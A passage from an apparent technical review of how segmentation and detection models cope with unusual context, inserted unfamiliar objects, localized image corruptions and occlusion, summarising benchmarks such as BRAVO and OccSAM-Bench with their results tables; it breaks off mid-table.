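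Current models still rely on context. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared how accurately models recognise objects beside things they usually appear with and beside things they rarely appear with. On COCO photographs, accuracy was 5.4 to 11.0 points lower for the rare pairings across detectors and general-purpose vision models. They also generated scenes with combinations that never occur in COCO's training images, such as a toaster with a giraffe. One fine-tuned model recognised 98% of objects shown alone but only 67% in these scenes. People's rate fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%, so the objects were still easy to see.

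Their comparisons give mixed evidence on whether more accurate models rely less on context. Larger networks did rely less on it. The gap for the detector Co-DINO was 9.5 points with a small backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features) and 5.4 with a large one. More training data did not reduce the reliance on context and may have increased it. On the generated scenes, the gap rose from 10.8 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, to 14.7 for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. It also rose over three generations of the DINO models, from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9 points, although the training method changed along with the data. A leading model usually has both a large network and a lot of training data, so its rank alone doesn't predict how much it relies on context.

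Whether more accurate models handle unusual surroundings better also depends on the measure. Gairola and colleagues trained 11 versions of the smaller Co-DINO on different kinds of altered images. Versions with higher overall COCO accuracy were also more accurate on objects in unusual company, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means the two orderings are the same, -1 that they are opposite). However, they also tended to lose more accuracy in those scenes, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 between overall accuracy and the size of the gap. With only 11 versions of one detector, this second correlation could be due to chance. The version with the smallest gap, 6.4 points, had it largely because its overall accuracy was low, 6 points below that of the standard version.

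Two other recent comparisons also show no clear link between accuracy and dependence on the surroundings. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested how well networks match pictures of objects after the surroundings are removed. DINOv2 scored 88.2% on full images and kept 67% of that score, while SigLIP2 scored 85.8% and kept 55%. ConvNeXt, which has no attention mechanism, scored 68.2% and kept 66%.

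In the other comparison, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested segmentation systems that outline whatever a text prompt names. They edited an object's surroundings to suggest something else, then prompted for that instead. For example, they put snow around a teddy bear and prompted for "polar bear". SAM 3 drew the best outlines when given the right name, and it accepted 7.9% of the misleading names. Grounded SAM 2 drew the second-best outlines but accepted 98.1%, while OpenSeeD drew the worst and accepted 4.7%.

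Networks also outline objects well but misclassify them in ordinary segmentation. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes this happening when the usual cues change, and notes that mIoU can fail to distinguish this error from a bad outline. The bus whose label changed to train is an example of this error.

### What weaker reliance costs in clean accuracy

Training a network to rely less on context doesn't have to lower its accuracy on unedited images, even if benchmarks reward that reliance. Shetty and colleagues added photographs with objects removed to UPerNet's training set. When they chose the objects at random, mIoU fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, because the program often removed beds, sofas and other large things that the inpainting network couldn't replace convincingly. When they favoured small objects, mIoU was almost unchanged, at 37.9%. The best version removed classes that UPerNet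 already segmented well and penalised it for still predicting them in the empty space, which raised mIoU slightly, to 38.5%.

This version also relied less on context. Removing cars affected the segmentation of road in 9% of images instead of 21%, and of sidewalk in 14% instead of 22%. On real streets without cars, IoU rose from 68% to 72% for road and from 40% to 46% for sidewalk. On streets with cars, IoU stayed at 86% for road and fell from 67% to 65% for sidewalk. The small loss on sidewalks fits the idea that cars had been a useful cue, but the overall score did not fall.

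In a smaller experiment with only three classes (car, road and sidewalk), however, the added images lowered the score from 77.4% to 74.2%. When both networks trained only on the two thirds of images that contained at least two of the classes, the added images raised it from 68% to 82%. It is odd that the network trained with added images did better on less data, and such large swings make either result hard to rely on.

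Later work on detectors mostly found gains from training on altered images. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved, resized and rotated objects and replaced their backgrounds. With new natural backgrounds, five detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects than before, while their false alarms fell. They also missed more objects in unedited photographs where the object did not suit the scene, so editing traces can't fully explain the misses. Adding about 11,000 altered images to one detector's training set raised its clean accuracy by 1.1% to 2.6%, depending on the type of edit, and cut missed objects by 9% to 21%. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects next to unlikely companions during training, which raised Co-DINO's overall COCO score from 51.8 to 52.9 and narrowed its gap from 9.2 to 8.5 points.

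When they kept a pre-trained DINOv3 network fixed and trained only its final layer, pasting objects into the training images narrowed the gap from 8.6 to between 5.7 and 5.9 points but lowered the overall score by 1.5 to 2.3 points. When they retrained the whole network, pasting narrowed the gap with almost no loss in overall score, and the best version raised it by 0.6 points. A network that can adjust all its features may learn to recognise the object itself better, while one with fixed features can only give less weight to the object's surroundings, which were often a reliable cue.

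## Inserting unfamiliar objects: labelling the scene and detecting the object

The 19 classes in Cityscapes include cars but not cows, so a cow pasted into one of its photographs has no correct label. A standard model still assigns each of the cow's pixels to one of the 19 classes, which is always wrong. Researchers call an object out-of-distribution (OOD) if its class is absent from the training labels. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a leading network labels a tiger in the street as a person with high confidence.

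In such an image, a model should label the road, buildings and cars around the cow correctly. Researchers score this on the valid pixels, which are those that still have a correct known class. The model should also give low confidence on the cow, so that other software in the vehicle can treat the labels there as unreliable.

A model's confidence usually comes from softmax, a formula that turns the 19 class scores for a pixel into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest number is the model's confidence in its predicted label. Cityscapes does not score confidence, so a model gets the same mIoU whether its wrong labels have a confidence of 30% or 99%. A high Cityscapes rank is therefore evidence that a model labels scenes well, but almost no evidence that it can detect an unfamiliar object.

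### From pasted to generated objects

In 2019, Blum and colleagues cut objects from ordinary photographs and pasted them onto Cityscapes images. The objects came from 12 classes, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes. Their sizes and positions were random, but mammals appeared more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. To stop developers tuning their methods to known objects, Blum and colleagues kept the 1,000 test images secret and built a second set that they planned to renew every three months with objects from the web.

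Ordinary pixels outnumber object pixels by 40 to 1 in the first set, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a method catches 95 of every 100 object pixels and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It then makes 200 false flags for every 95 correct ones, so about two thirds of the flagged area is ordinary street. Blum and colleagues therefore ranked methods by average precision, which falls when many of the flagged pixels are false alarms.

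They applied all the methods to one segmentation network, DeepLab-v3+, and measured mIoU only on unaltered photographs. Their results compare ways of estimating confidence, so they can't show whether more accurate segmentation models are better at detecting unfamiliar objects, or how well any model labels the street around one.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, replaced pasting with inpainting by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their program cuts a random square from the lower three quarters of a Cityscapes photograph, along with a margin of the surrounding street, and fills the square with random noise. Stable Diffusion then removes the noise step by step, guided by the margin and by a prompt that asks for, say, a photo of an elephant. A second model, given the word "elephant", finds the animal's outline, which gives the mask of pixels without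 a valid label. The program pastes the square back into the photograph, then adds and removes some noise to hide the seams.

The generator can match an object to the light around it, which pasting cannot do. But the squares cover between 3% and 12.5% of the picture, so small or distant objects are rare. The squares' size and position are also chosen at random, without accounting for perspective. As with other generated edits, some of the original labels beside the object may no longer be correct.

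Loiseau and colleagues generated 23,040 images and selected 656 realistic ones by hand, rejecting those with odd colours or only part of an animal. They then tested 40 segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes. The models' detection scores on the 656 images correlated at about 0.8 with their scores on real photographs of unexpected objects. The correlation was somewhat weaker when all 23,040 images were used.

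They also inpainted cars as a control. The models responded to the generated cars much as they did to real ones, but quite differently to the generated unfamiliar objects. Traces of the editing are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low confidence on the unfamiliar objects.

Realism mattered much less when Loiseau and colleagues used the images for training. They fine-tuned a detection method called RbA and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which rose from 78.4% to 84.9% with the hand-picked images and to 84.8% with all of them. It rose to 85.3% with images made by simply pasting in objects from COCO photographs.

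More recent generators offer more variety and better physics. *ClimaOoD* (2025) provides over 10,000 generated images with masks, covering six driving scenarios and varied weather. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inpaints unusual objects either on free road or in place of a known object. Replacing a known object is interesting for testing reliance on context, because an armchair in place of a parked car has surroundings that suggest a car.

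In *PhysInsert*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor to add the shadow that a new object would cast on the scene, which none of the methods described so far was built to do. They rendered 12,951 pairs of images from computer-modelled scenes, each pair with and without one object, and recomputed the shadows, mirror images and reflections each time. During training, one map marks where the object should be and another marks where the rest of the scene should change because of it. On 400 test cases, GPT-5.5 rated the results at 3.52 for physical plausibility, about the same as the 3.48 it gave Google's Nano Banana Pro.

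An editor like this could answer the objection that pasted cars have no shadows, but it makes labelling harder. When Gong and colleagues described the object's position in words, its outline overlapped the intended one by only 56%, so a tester would have to find the object again after each edit. The editor also regenerates the whole picture, so the tester would have to check all the old labels too. Gong and colleagues tested the quality of the edited images but did not run segmentation models on them.

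### How the BRAVO challenge scores a model

The 2024 BRAVO challenge scored the same models on both tasks. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, report nearly 100 submissions. Teams in the first track could train only on Cityscapes, while those in the second could combine seven street-scene datasets. The test images came in six subsets.

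| Subset | Content | Images | Tasks scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real streets in fog, rain and snow and at night | – | Labelling |
| SMIYC | Real streets with unfamiliar objects | – | Detection |
| Synobjs | Cityscapes images with inpainted objects of 26 unfamiliar classes | 656 | Both |
| Synrain | Cityscapes images with raindrops on the lens | 500 | Labelling |
| Synflare | Cityscapes images with light flares | 308 | Labelling |
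| Out-of-context | Cityscapes images with random backgrounds | 329 | Labelling |

Loiseau and colleagues hand-picked the 656 images with inserted objects. All four edited subsets use the 500 Cityscapes validation photographs, so some photographs must appear more than once among the 656.

The semantic score combines six measures, and the OOD score combines three more. The table shows them for the winning model, which Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) describe in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. For measures where a lower value is better, the calculation uses 100 minus the value.

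| Measure | What it captures | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | | |
| mIoU | Accuracy of the labels | 76.7 |
| Expected calibration error | Gap between confidence and actual accuracy (lower is better) | 2.0 |
| AUROC | Chance that a correct pixel has higher confidence than a wrong one | 91.4 |
| FPR@95 | Share of wrong pixels above a confidence threshold that keeps 95% of correct ones (lower is better) | 38.8 |
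| AUPR-Success | How well high confidence picks out correct pixels | 99.4 |
| AUPR-Error | How well low confidence picks out wrong pixels | 40.0 |
| **OOD** | | |
| AUROC | Chance that an object pixel has lower confidence than a valid one | 97.7 |
| FPR@95 | Share of valid pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of object pixels (lower is better) | 12.9 |
| AUPRC | How well low confidence picks out object pixels | 81.7 |

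The semantic score $S$ is the harmonic mean of the first six measures, and the OOD score $O$ is the harmonic mean of the other three. For the winner they are 69.8 and 88.1. The BRAVO index, which decides the ranking, is the harmonic mean of these two:

$$\text{index} = \frac{2SO}{S+O} = \frac{2 \times 69.8 \times 88.1}{69.8 + 88.1} = 77.9$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its inputs, so excellent labelling can't make up for poor detection. Scores of 90 and 10 would give an index of 18, whereas an ordinary average would give 50.

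The same arithmetic makes the semantic score a poor measure of accuracy. If the winner's mIoU had been 60%, with everything else unchanged, its semantic score would have fallen by only about 3 points. Raising AUPR-Error from 40 to 50 would have added more than 4 points.

AUPR-Error also tends to favour inaccurate models. If confidence scores were random, it would equal the share of wrong pixels, so the baseline is 20% for a model that gets 20% of pixels wrong and 5% for one that gets 5% wrong. Among the 18 methods that Kerssies and colleagues list, the three with the lowest mIoU, between 43% and 45%, have the three highest AUPR-Error values. The researchers suggest that accurate models' errors may be harder to identify simply because they are rarer.

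### Whether labelling and detection go together

Across the submissions, Vu and colleagues found almost no correlation (-0.05) between the semantic and OOD scores. Many of the submissions were variants from the same few teams, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent models.

Because the semantic score depends so little on accuracy, mIoU is a better measure for testing whether accurate models detect unfamiliar objects. Across the 18 methods, mIoU on the altered images has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the OOD score. This correlation comes from the winning team's six models based on DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a very large image collection. Most of these models rank high on both measures. Among the other 12 methods, the correlation is about -0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few methods, so there is no sign outside the DINOv2 models that accuracy helps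 or harms detection.

Vu and colleagues also compared how the submissions rank on each subset. Scores in fog, rain and snow correlate closely with one another, at 0.92 to 0.97, but scores on the images with inserted objects correlate with those on the other subsets at only 0.50 to 0.74. This might mean that inserted objects disrupt labelling in a way that bad weather does not.

A simpler explanation for part of the disagreement is how the models are scored. A model's score for fog comes only from semantic measures, while its score for inserted objects combines semantic and OOD measures, which are almost uncorrelated. The average of two uncorrelated, equally variable scores has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with each of them. So even if the models' semantic scores for fog and for inserted objects were perfectly correlated, their overall scores on the two subsets would correlate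 at only about 0.7. The actual correlation for fog is 0.54, which leaves some disagreement to explain, though less than it first appears.

The real photographs of unfamiliar objects are a purer test of detection. Scores on them are almost uncorrelated with scores for fog, rain and snow (correlations between -0.04 and 0.03), but correlate at 0.69 with the inserted-object scores.

### The same network with two decoders

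The winning team's experiments show that a more accurate model can score much lower on inserted objects. Kerssies and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of DINOv2 on Cityscapes and attached a decoder, the part that turns a network's internal features into labels. The decoder was usually a single linear layer, but for one version of the giant network, ViT-g, they used Mask2Former, which predicts a set of masks with a class for each and combines them. The winner was the smaller ViT-L, which divided the image into finer patches.

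| | ViT-L, fine patches, linear | ViT-g, linear | ViT-g, Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU on altered images | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Semantic score | 69.8 | 70.0 | 49.7 |
| OOD score | 88.1 | 83.4 | 92.1 |
| Score on inserted-object images | 76.7 | 74.7 | 64.3 |
| BRAVO index | 77.9 | 76.1 | 64.5 |

The Mask2Former version had the highest mIoU of the 18 methods but scored 64.3 on the images with inserted objects, compared with 76.7 for the winner. The two ViT-g models are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the decoder, and their scores on these images are 10.4 points apart.

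The Mask2Former version also had the highest OOD score, although the results above suggest accuracy without robustness. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the object pixels, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the valid ones, compared with 15.3% for the linear version. Kerssies and colleagues think predicting a separate mask for each class helps. A linear decoder's 19 confidences must add up to 100%, so the highest can't be below about 5%, whereas Mask2Former's can all be close to zero when none of its masks covers a pixel.

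Its weakness was its confidence on ordinary parts of the street. The threshold that kept 95% of its correct pixels also kept 63.6% of its wrong ones, and its AUPR-Error was 23.2. The linear version's figures were 37.6% and 39.3. Replacing only these two values with the linear version's would close nearly the whole gap in the semantic score.

So the lower score on inserted objects probably does not mean that the objects disrupted the model's labelling or that the model overlooked them. However, Kerssies and colleagues do not report mIoU for each subset, so accuracy could have dropped on those 656 images. The weakness they found still matters in a vehicle because it makes the model's ordinary mistakes harder to catch.

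### Highly ranked Cityscapes models in BRAVO

A team from McGill University entered HMSA, using existing public weights trained on Cityscapes. HMSA is the method behind NVIDIA SemSeg, which had the best Cityscapes score and the second-most failures in the 2022 insertion test. HMSA's semantic score of 70.6 nearly matched the best DINOv2 model's 70.8, but its OOD score was 24.2, so its index was only 36.0.

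HMSA therefore scored well on BRAVO's semantic measures for altered streets but was very poor at detecting unfamiliar objects. The 2022 failures were different because the inserted cars and people had correct labels and confidence did not affect the score. The only finding common to both tests is that a high Cityscapes rank did not prevent failure. HMSA's results also don't establish that high accuracy causes poor detection, as the DINOv2 model with Mask2Former was the best of the 18 at both mIoU and detection.

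Averaging HMSA's predictions with those of two Mask2Former models raised the OOD score to 58.2 and lowered the semantic score to 64.3. The combined model had an mIoU of 73.9%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 52.7 points on average.

InternImage, whose Cityscapes entry is among the nine leaders, won the second track. The version in BRAVO was trained on Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, another street-scene dataset. Its semantic score of 69.3 was close to the overall winner's, but its OOD score of 57.1 was about 31 points below the winner's. A clustering step, added to find regions unlike anything in training, contributed less than one point of the OOD score. Across the challenge, Vu and colleagues were surprised to find that access to more training datasets did not improve the results.

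### Clean scores and later results

The BRAVO results omit the models' scores on unaltered Cityscapes images, so they can't show how far each model's score dropped. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on both unaltered and altered images for three models trained on Cityscapes. One is the paper's own model, EoMT, which predicts masks inside the main network, without a separate decoder. The last column gives AUPRC for detecting unfamiliar objects.

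| Model | Clean mIoU | BRAVO mIoU | Drop | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former with Swin-L | 83.3% | 69.4% | 13.9 points | 56.8 |
| Mask2Former with DINOv2 | 84.5% | 78.0% | 6.5 points | 68.7 |
| EoMT with DINOv2 | 84.2% | 77.2% | 7.0 points | 89.7 |

The models ranked in the same order on clean and altered images, and the model with the lowest clean score lost the most. But a gap of about one point on Cityscapes grew to eight or nine points on BRAVO, so the size of the gap was hard to predict from the clean scores. The BRAVO figure also averages over weather, flares and inserted objects.

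The clean scores were even less useful for predicting detection. The two DINOv2 models differ by 0.3 points on Cityscapes but by 21 points in detecting unfamiliar objects, and the slightly less accurate model is the better detector. The result also complicates the case for Mask2Former as a detector. In the 2024 experiments, it raised AUPRC from 74.3 to 84.1 on the giant network, but here it reached only 68.7 on a smaller network with extra components.

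The organisers opened a second round in May 2025. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) describes the same six subsets and a new track for models trained only on synthetic images, but gives no results.

The McGill researchers have since questioned how general DINOv2's advantage is. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) compared ResNet50, Swin-B and DINOv2 backbones within the same Mask2Former design. They used pairs of Cityscapes images that were identical except for an added unfamiliar object, and measured how often the image with the object had the higher overall uncertainty. This is easier than outlining the object, because a method only has to detect that something is wrong somewhere in the image.

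In Smith and Ferrie's tests, no backbone was consistently best, and DINOv2 did not dominate as it had in BRAVO. They had difficulty training the DINOv2 version and used a smaller network than the BRAVO winner's, so their result is only weak evidence against DINOv2.

They also compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. One method, which combines the model's predictions for the current video frame with those for earlier frames, was exceptionally good at detecting the added objects. Smith and Ferrie attribute much of this to the way the test images were made. The object is in the edited frame but not in the earlier ones, whereas a car approaching a real sofa on the road would usually have seen it for several frames.

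## Covering part of the image: accuracy inside and outside the hidden area

A tester who alters a known area of an image can measure accuracy separately inside and outside that area. Woodlief and colleagues did not do this. Accuracy inside the area shows how well a network labels what the alteration obscures, while accuracy outside it shows whether the alteration also causes errors in parts of the street that are still fully visible.

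### Two scores for one image

Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, divided street images into square patches and altered a random selection of them, for example by adding artificial snow. If $x$ is the original image and $c(x)$ is the same image with snow all over it, the test image is

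$$x' = M \cdot c(x) + (1 - M) \cdot x$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 for pixels in the selected patches and 0 elsewhere. The network labels the whole of $x'$ and gets two scores:

$$A_{\text{covered}} = \frac{\sum_i M_i \, \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)}{\sum_i M_i} \qquad A_{\text{uncovered}} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - M_i) \, \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)}{\sum_i (1 - M_i)}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted label of pixel $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't.

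Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use the covered score to test whether a network can label the altered pixels from their clean surroundings. The uncovered score measures how well the patches' effect stays within the covered area. The uncovered pixels are identical to those in the original image, so any loss of accuracy on them must come from the patches.

Suppose half of a 100-pixel image is covered. Model G correctly labels 20 of the 50 covered pixels (40%) and 45 of the 50 uncovered ones (90%), while Model H correctly labels 35 (70%) and 30 (60%). Both have an overall accuracy of 65%, but Model G is much better at keeping the covered area from affecting its labels elsewhere, while Model H labels more of the covered area correctly.

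### Fourteen networks on half-covered streets

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested 14 networks on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which they resized to save computing time. They gave each 256-by-256-pixel patch a 50% chance of being altered, making a new selection for every image. The alterations were a change in brightness, artificial snow and random noise, each at three strengths.

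The 14 networks are versions of seven designs that are fast enough for many real-time uses, and none is among the current Cityscapes leaders. Twelve of the networks rely mainly on convolution, which combines information from neighbouring pixels. The other two, SegFormer-B0 and SegFormer-B1, are transformers, which can combine information from anywhere in the image.

The table shows five of the 14 networks at the highest strength. The clean scores of all 14 lie between 70.6% and 83.2%. This is low for pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, so the published figures are probably per-class accuracies averaged over all classes, even though the formulas use pixel counts.

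| Network | Clean | Uncovered: brightness | Uncovered: snow | Uncovered: noise | Covered: brightness | Covered: snow | Covered: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet23 | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.1% | 59.8% | 51.2% | 18.5% | 13.7% |
| BiSeNet (ResNet-101) | 82.3% | 74.1% | 68.2% | 70.7% | 53.7% | 19.8% | 22.4% |
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 78.6% | 74.5% | 77.7% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 42.2% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3% | 75.7% | 69.9% | 73.0% | 62.0% | 19.6% | 34.8% |
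| BiSeNet (X39) | 70.6% | 54.9% | 51.3% | 43.4% | 34.7% | 20.6% | 12.1% |

DDRNet23 had the highest score on clean images of the 14 networks. With heavy noise on half the image, its accuracy on the other half fell by 23.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for SegFormer-B1 and 6.3 for SegFormer-B0. It was 2.3 points more accurate than SegFormer-B1 without the noise but 17.9 points less accurate with it. The more accurate model was clearly less robust here, whether robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy or by the accuracy that remains.

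The result depends on how strong the alteration is. DDRNet23 still led SegFormer-B1 on uncovered pixels with the mildest brightness change (81.7% against 80.2%), but it was already behind with the mildest snow (71.8% against 77.3%).

How well clean accuracy predicts accuracy on uncovered pixels also depends on which networks are compared. BiSeNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, the second most accurate network on clean images, came third on uncovered pixels under heavy snow and noise, behind the two SegFormers. The two least accurate networks did worst on uncovered pixels under all three alterations at full strength. Across all 14 networks, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on uncovered pixels is about 0.56 under heavy snow or noise. The main exceptions to the clean ranking are the SegFormers, whose advantage Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute largely to attention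 across the whole image. The comparison includes only two small transformers, both from the SegFormer family, so it can't show whether the advantage comes from attention or from other features of SegFormer.

On the covered pixels, no network was consistently best under snow or brightness changes. Under heavy snow, all 14 networks scored between 12% and 25%, and the best was a DeepLabV3 network with the third-lowest clean accuracy. The SegFormers had a large lead only under noise.

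When snow covered a small share of the image, two DeepLabV3 networks did about as well as the SegFormers both inside and outside the covered area, but their errors grew faster as that share increased. With noise instead of snow, the SegFormers did better even when little of the image was covered.

The models' ranking reverses when an attacker optimises the altered pixels to cause errors. Attacks confined to a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the centre of the image cut SegFormer's accuracy outside the patch from 73% to 25%, while DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone lost far less accuracy.

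### How a snowy patch differs from a van

A van parked in front of a bus completely hides part of it, and the correct label for those pixels becomes "van". If a snowy patch covers the bus instead, the correct labels don't change, and the bus may still show through. High accuracy inside the covered area can therefore mean either that the network inferred the bus from its surroundings or that the bus was still visible. The second explanation is much more likely for mild brightness changes.

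The patches also have straight edges that cut across objects at random, and they contain textures that are rare in the training photographs. A van has a familiar shape and texture. A network that loses 23 points on clean pixels beside squares of noise may be reacting to the unfamiliar noise, and might lose very little beside a van. But the van adds a misleading cue that noise doesn't, because it looks like it belongs in the scene.

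The uncovered score is more useful than the covered score for predicting accuracy around a real obstacle, because neither an artificial cover nor a real obstacle changes the content or labels of the pixels it measures. The covered score has no direct equivalent in ordinary segmentation, which labels only what is visible and not what is hidden behind it.

Amodal segmentation is a related task in which a model predicts the full shape of partly hidden objects as well as the visible labels. To train and test such models, Breitenstein and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Amodal Cityscapes*, pasted people and vehicles from some Cityscapes photographs into others. They kept two labels for every covered pixel, one for the pasted object and one for what it hides. They moved each object sideways at random but kept its vertical position in the image, so that its size roughly suited its distance. The pasted objects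 cover about 6% of the average training image.

The model sorts the 19 classes into four groups: fixed surroundings, poles and signs, people, and vehicles. For each pixel and each group, it either picks a class or predicts that the group is absent, so it can label the same pixel as a rider and as the grass behind the rider. The 500 test images come from the Cityscapes validation set and include labels for the visible scene, so researchers could also use them to test ordinary models on inserted objects.

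### Solid objects in surgical images

Distinguishing between visible and hidden shapes can change which model looks most robust. Ho, Le and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Seeing Through the Tool* with OccSAM-Bench, a test based on 636 colonoscopy images of polyps. They pasted surgical instruments over the polyps or blanked out a rectangle, hiding up to 20%, 20% to 40%, or 40% to 60% of each polyp. They tested seven models from the Segment Anything (SAM) family, which outline an object that a user marks with a box or a point.

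Ho and colleagues compared each predicted outline with three targets: the visible part of the polyp, the hidden part, and the whole polyp. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the prediction and the target, divided by the sum of their areas. The table gives the scores, as percentages, for the largest of the three image sets, with instruments hiding 40% to 60% of the polyp.

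| Model | Clean | Whole polyp | Visible part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 92.8 | 63.1 | 74.8 | 30.4 |
| MedSAM2 | 91.2 | 75.8 | 58.6 | 73.6 |
| MedSAM3 | 90.8 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 40.6 |
| SAM 2 | 90.7 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| SAM | 88.4 | 56.7 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| SAM-Med2D | 85.4 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 62.9 |
| MedSAM | 70.9 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 78.7 |

Ho and colleagues distinguish "occluder-aware" models, such as SAM 3, which mostly leave the instrument out of their outlines, from "occluder-agnostic" models, MedSAM and MedSAM2, which often continue the outline across it. Continuing the outline raises the score for the whole polyp, whether the model has inferred the hidden shape or mistaken the instrument for tissue. MedSAM's score of 28.1 on the visible part suggests that it mistakes the instrument for tissue. MedSAM2 scores much higher on that part, so some of its outlines probably do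 follow the hidden shape.

SAM 3 had the highest clean score on all three image sets. Under the most severe covering, it also had the highest score for the visible part of the polyp on all three, but MedSAM2 had the highest score for the whole polyp. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between clean scores and scores under severe covering was 0.82 to 0.88 for the visible part, depending on the image set, but only 0.21 to 0.68 for the whole polyp, although both used the same predictions. Cityscapes labels correspond to the visible part, for which the ranking changed little.

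Ho and colleagues argue that adapting models to clean medical images made some of them fragile. MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which did worst on visible tissue, also had the lowest scores on clean images, so they are not examples of trading robustness for high accuracy.

Blank rectangles and instruments lowered scores by similar amounts until they hid more than 40% of the polyp. Beyond that, the general-purpose models averaged 79.9 on the visible part with rectangles and 64.9 with instruments, while the medical models averaged 63.1 and 52.0. Tests with blank patches may therefore underestimate the effect of a solid object. This is probably the most useful result for street scenes because it compares missing information with a misleading object.

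The scores don't transfer to street scenes because these models outline one object at a time and receive a box drawn around the whole polyp, including the hidden part. A street-scene model would never get such a box. Some results are also erratic. On the smallest set, which has 60 images, SAM scored 88.6 on the visible part with light covering, 91.4 with moderate covering and 38.8 with severe covering.

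### Blanking out scattered patches

In *PRISM*, Wang, Han and Zhang (2026) tested segmentation of whole scenes when parts of the image were missing. PRISM is a network that groups image features into object-like units, compares them with patterns stored during training, and fills in missing information over several rounds. They masked 30% of the patches in validation images from ADE20K. None of the models had been trained on masked images.

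| Model | Clean mIoU | mIoU with 30% masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 44.8% | 39.7% | 5.1 points |
| PVTv2-B1 | 42.5% | 34.8% | 7.7 points |
| XCiT-T12 | 39.9% | 32.2% | 7.7 points |
| BiXT-Ti/16 | 39.2% | 30.5% | 8.7 points |

The four models kept the same accuracy ranking after masking, and the most accurate model lost the least accuracy. This is weak evidence of a general pattern because there were only four models, and one was designed for this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues also report only one score per image set, so the errors could be inside the masked patches, outside them or both.

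Their other experiments show that models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness. In image classification, turning off PRISM's stored patterns lowered its accuracy from 80.3% to 80.2% on clean images, but from 44.6% to 37.8% when 80% of the patches were masked. In object detection on COCO photographs, DaViT-T scored 44.0 and PRISM 43.6 on clean images, but when a block hid half of each of two objects, DaViT-T scored 31.5 and PRISM 34.2.

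Scattered patches usually leave part of every large object visible, so in a street scene they resemble dirt on the lens more than a van in front of a bus. The detection test uses a blank block, which is closer to the van but still easier to recognise as foreign. Wang and colleagues note that their results need checking on real occlusion.

### Rendered streets sorted by how much is hidden

Computer graphics can produce natural overlaps and an exact record of what each object hides. For *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) rendered 25,000 street scenes, each with a different layout, and recorded the visible fraction of every person and vehicle. They tested a Cityscapes-trained DeepLab v3+ network on 24,000 of the images and broke down its scores by visible fraction, distance and class.

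People and riders scored highest when nothing covered them, but cars and buses scored highest when they were partly hidden. Wrenninge and Unger think this is because Cityscapes streets are so crowded that fully visible vehicles are rare in the training photographs. A detector trained on KITTI, another driving dataset with many more solitary cars, was most reliable on unobstructed cars, which fits that explanation. For the same detector, a person 80% hidden at 10 metres was about as hard to detect as a fully visible one more than 50 metres away.

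The result for buses needs caution because DeepLab's IoU for buses was 89.1% on real Cityscapes images but only 15.8% on the rendered ones, so it was failing on most of the rendered buses for reasons other than occlusion. IoU fell from 95.4% to 72.7% for cars, and only from 82.3% to 78.7% for people. Wrenninge and Unger broke down the scores by occlusion for only one segmentation network, so the experiment can't be used to compare models. It does show that covering part of an object doesn't always lower its score, and that a test that counts every overlap as damage could give misleading results for a network trained on busy streets.

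### Real photographs graded by occlusion

Hand-graded photographs avoid both editing traces and rendering. In *COCO-OLAC*, Wei, Wang and Bhalerao (2024) graded the 5,000 COCO validation photographs by how much of the most heavily hidden object is covered. A photograph is "low" if no labelled object is covered, "mid" if the most hidden object is at most half covered, and "high" if it is more than half covered. They had to estimate the hidden area by eye because COCO outlines only the visible parts of objects.

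Six models were tested on panoptic segmentation, which separates individual objects and gives every pixel a class. The score, panoptic quality, rises as a model finds more of the objects and outlines them more accurately.

| Model | Low | Mid | High | Drop from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 56.8 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 10.1 |
| Mask DINO | 56.6 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 8.3 |
| MaskFormer | 52.6 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 11.4 |
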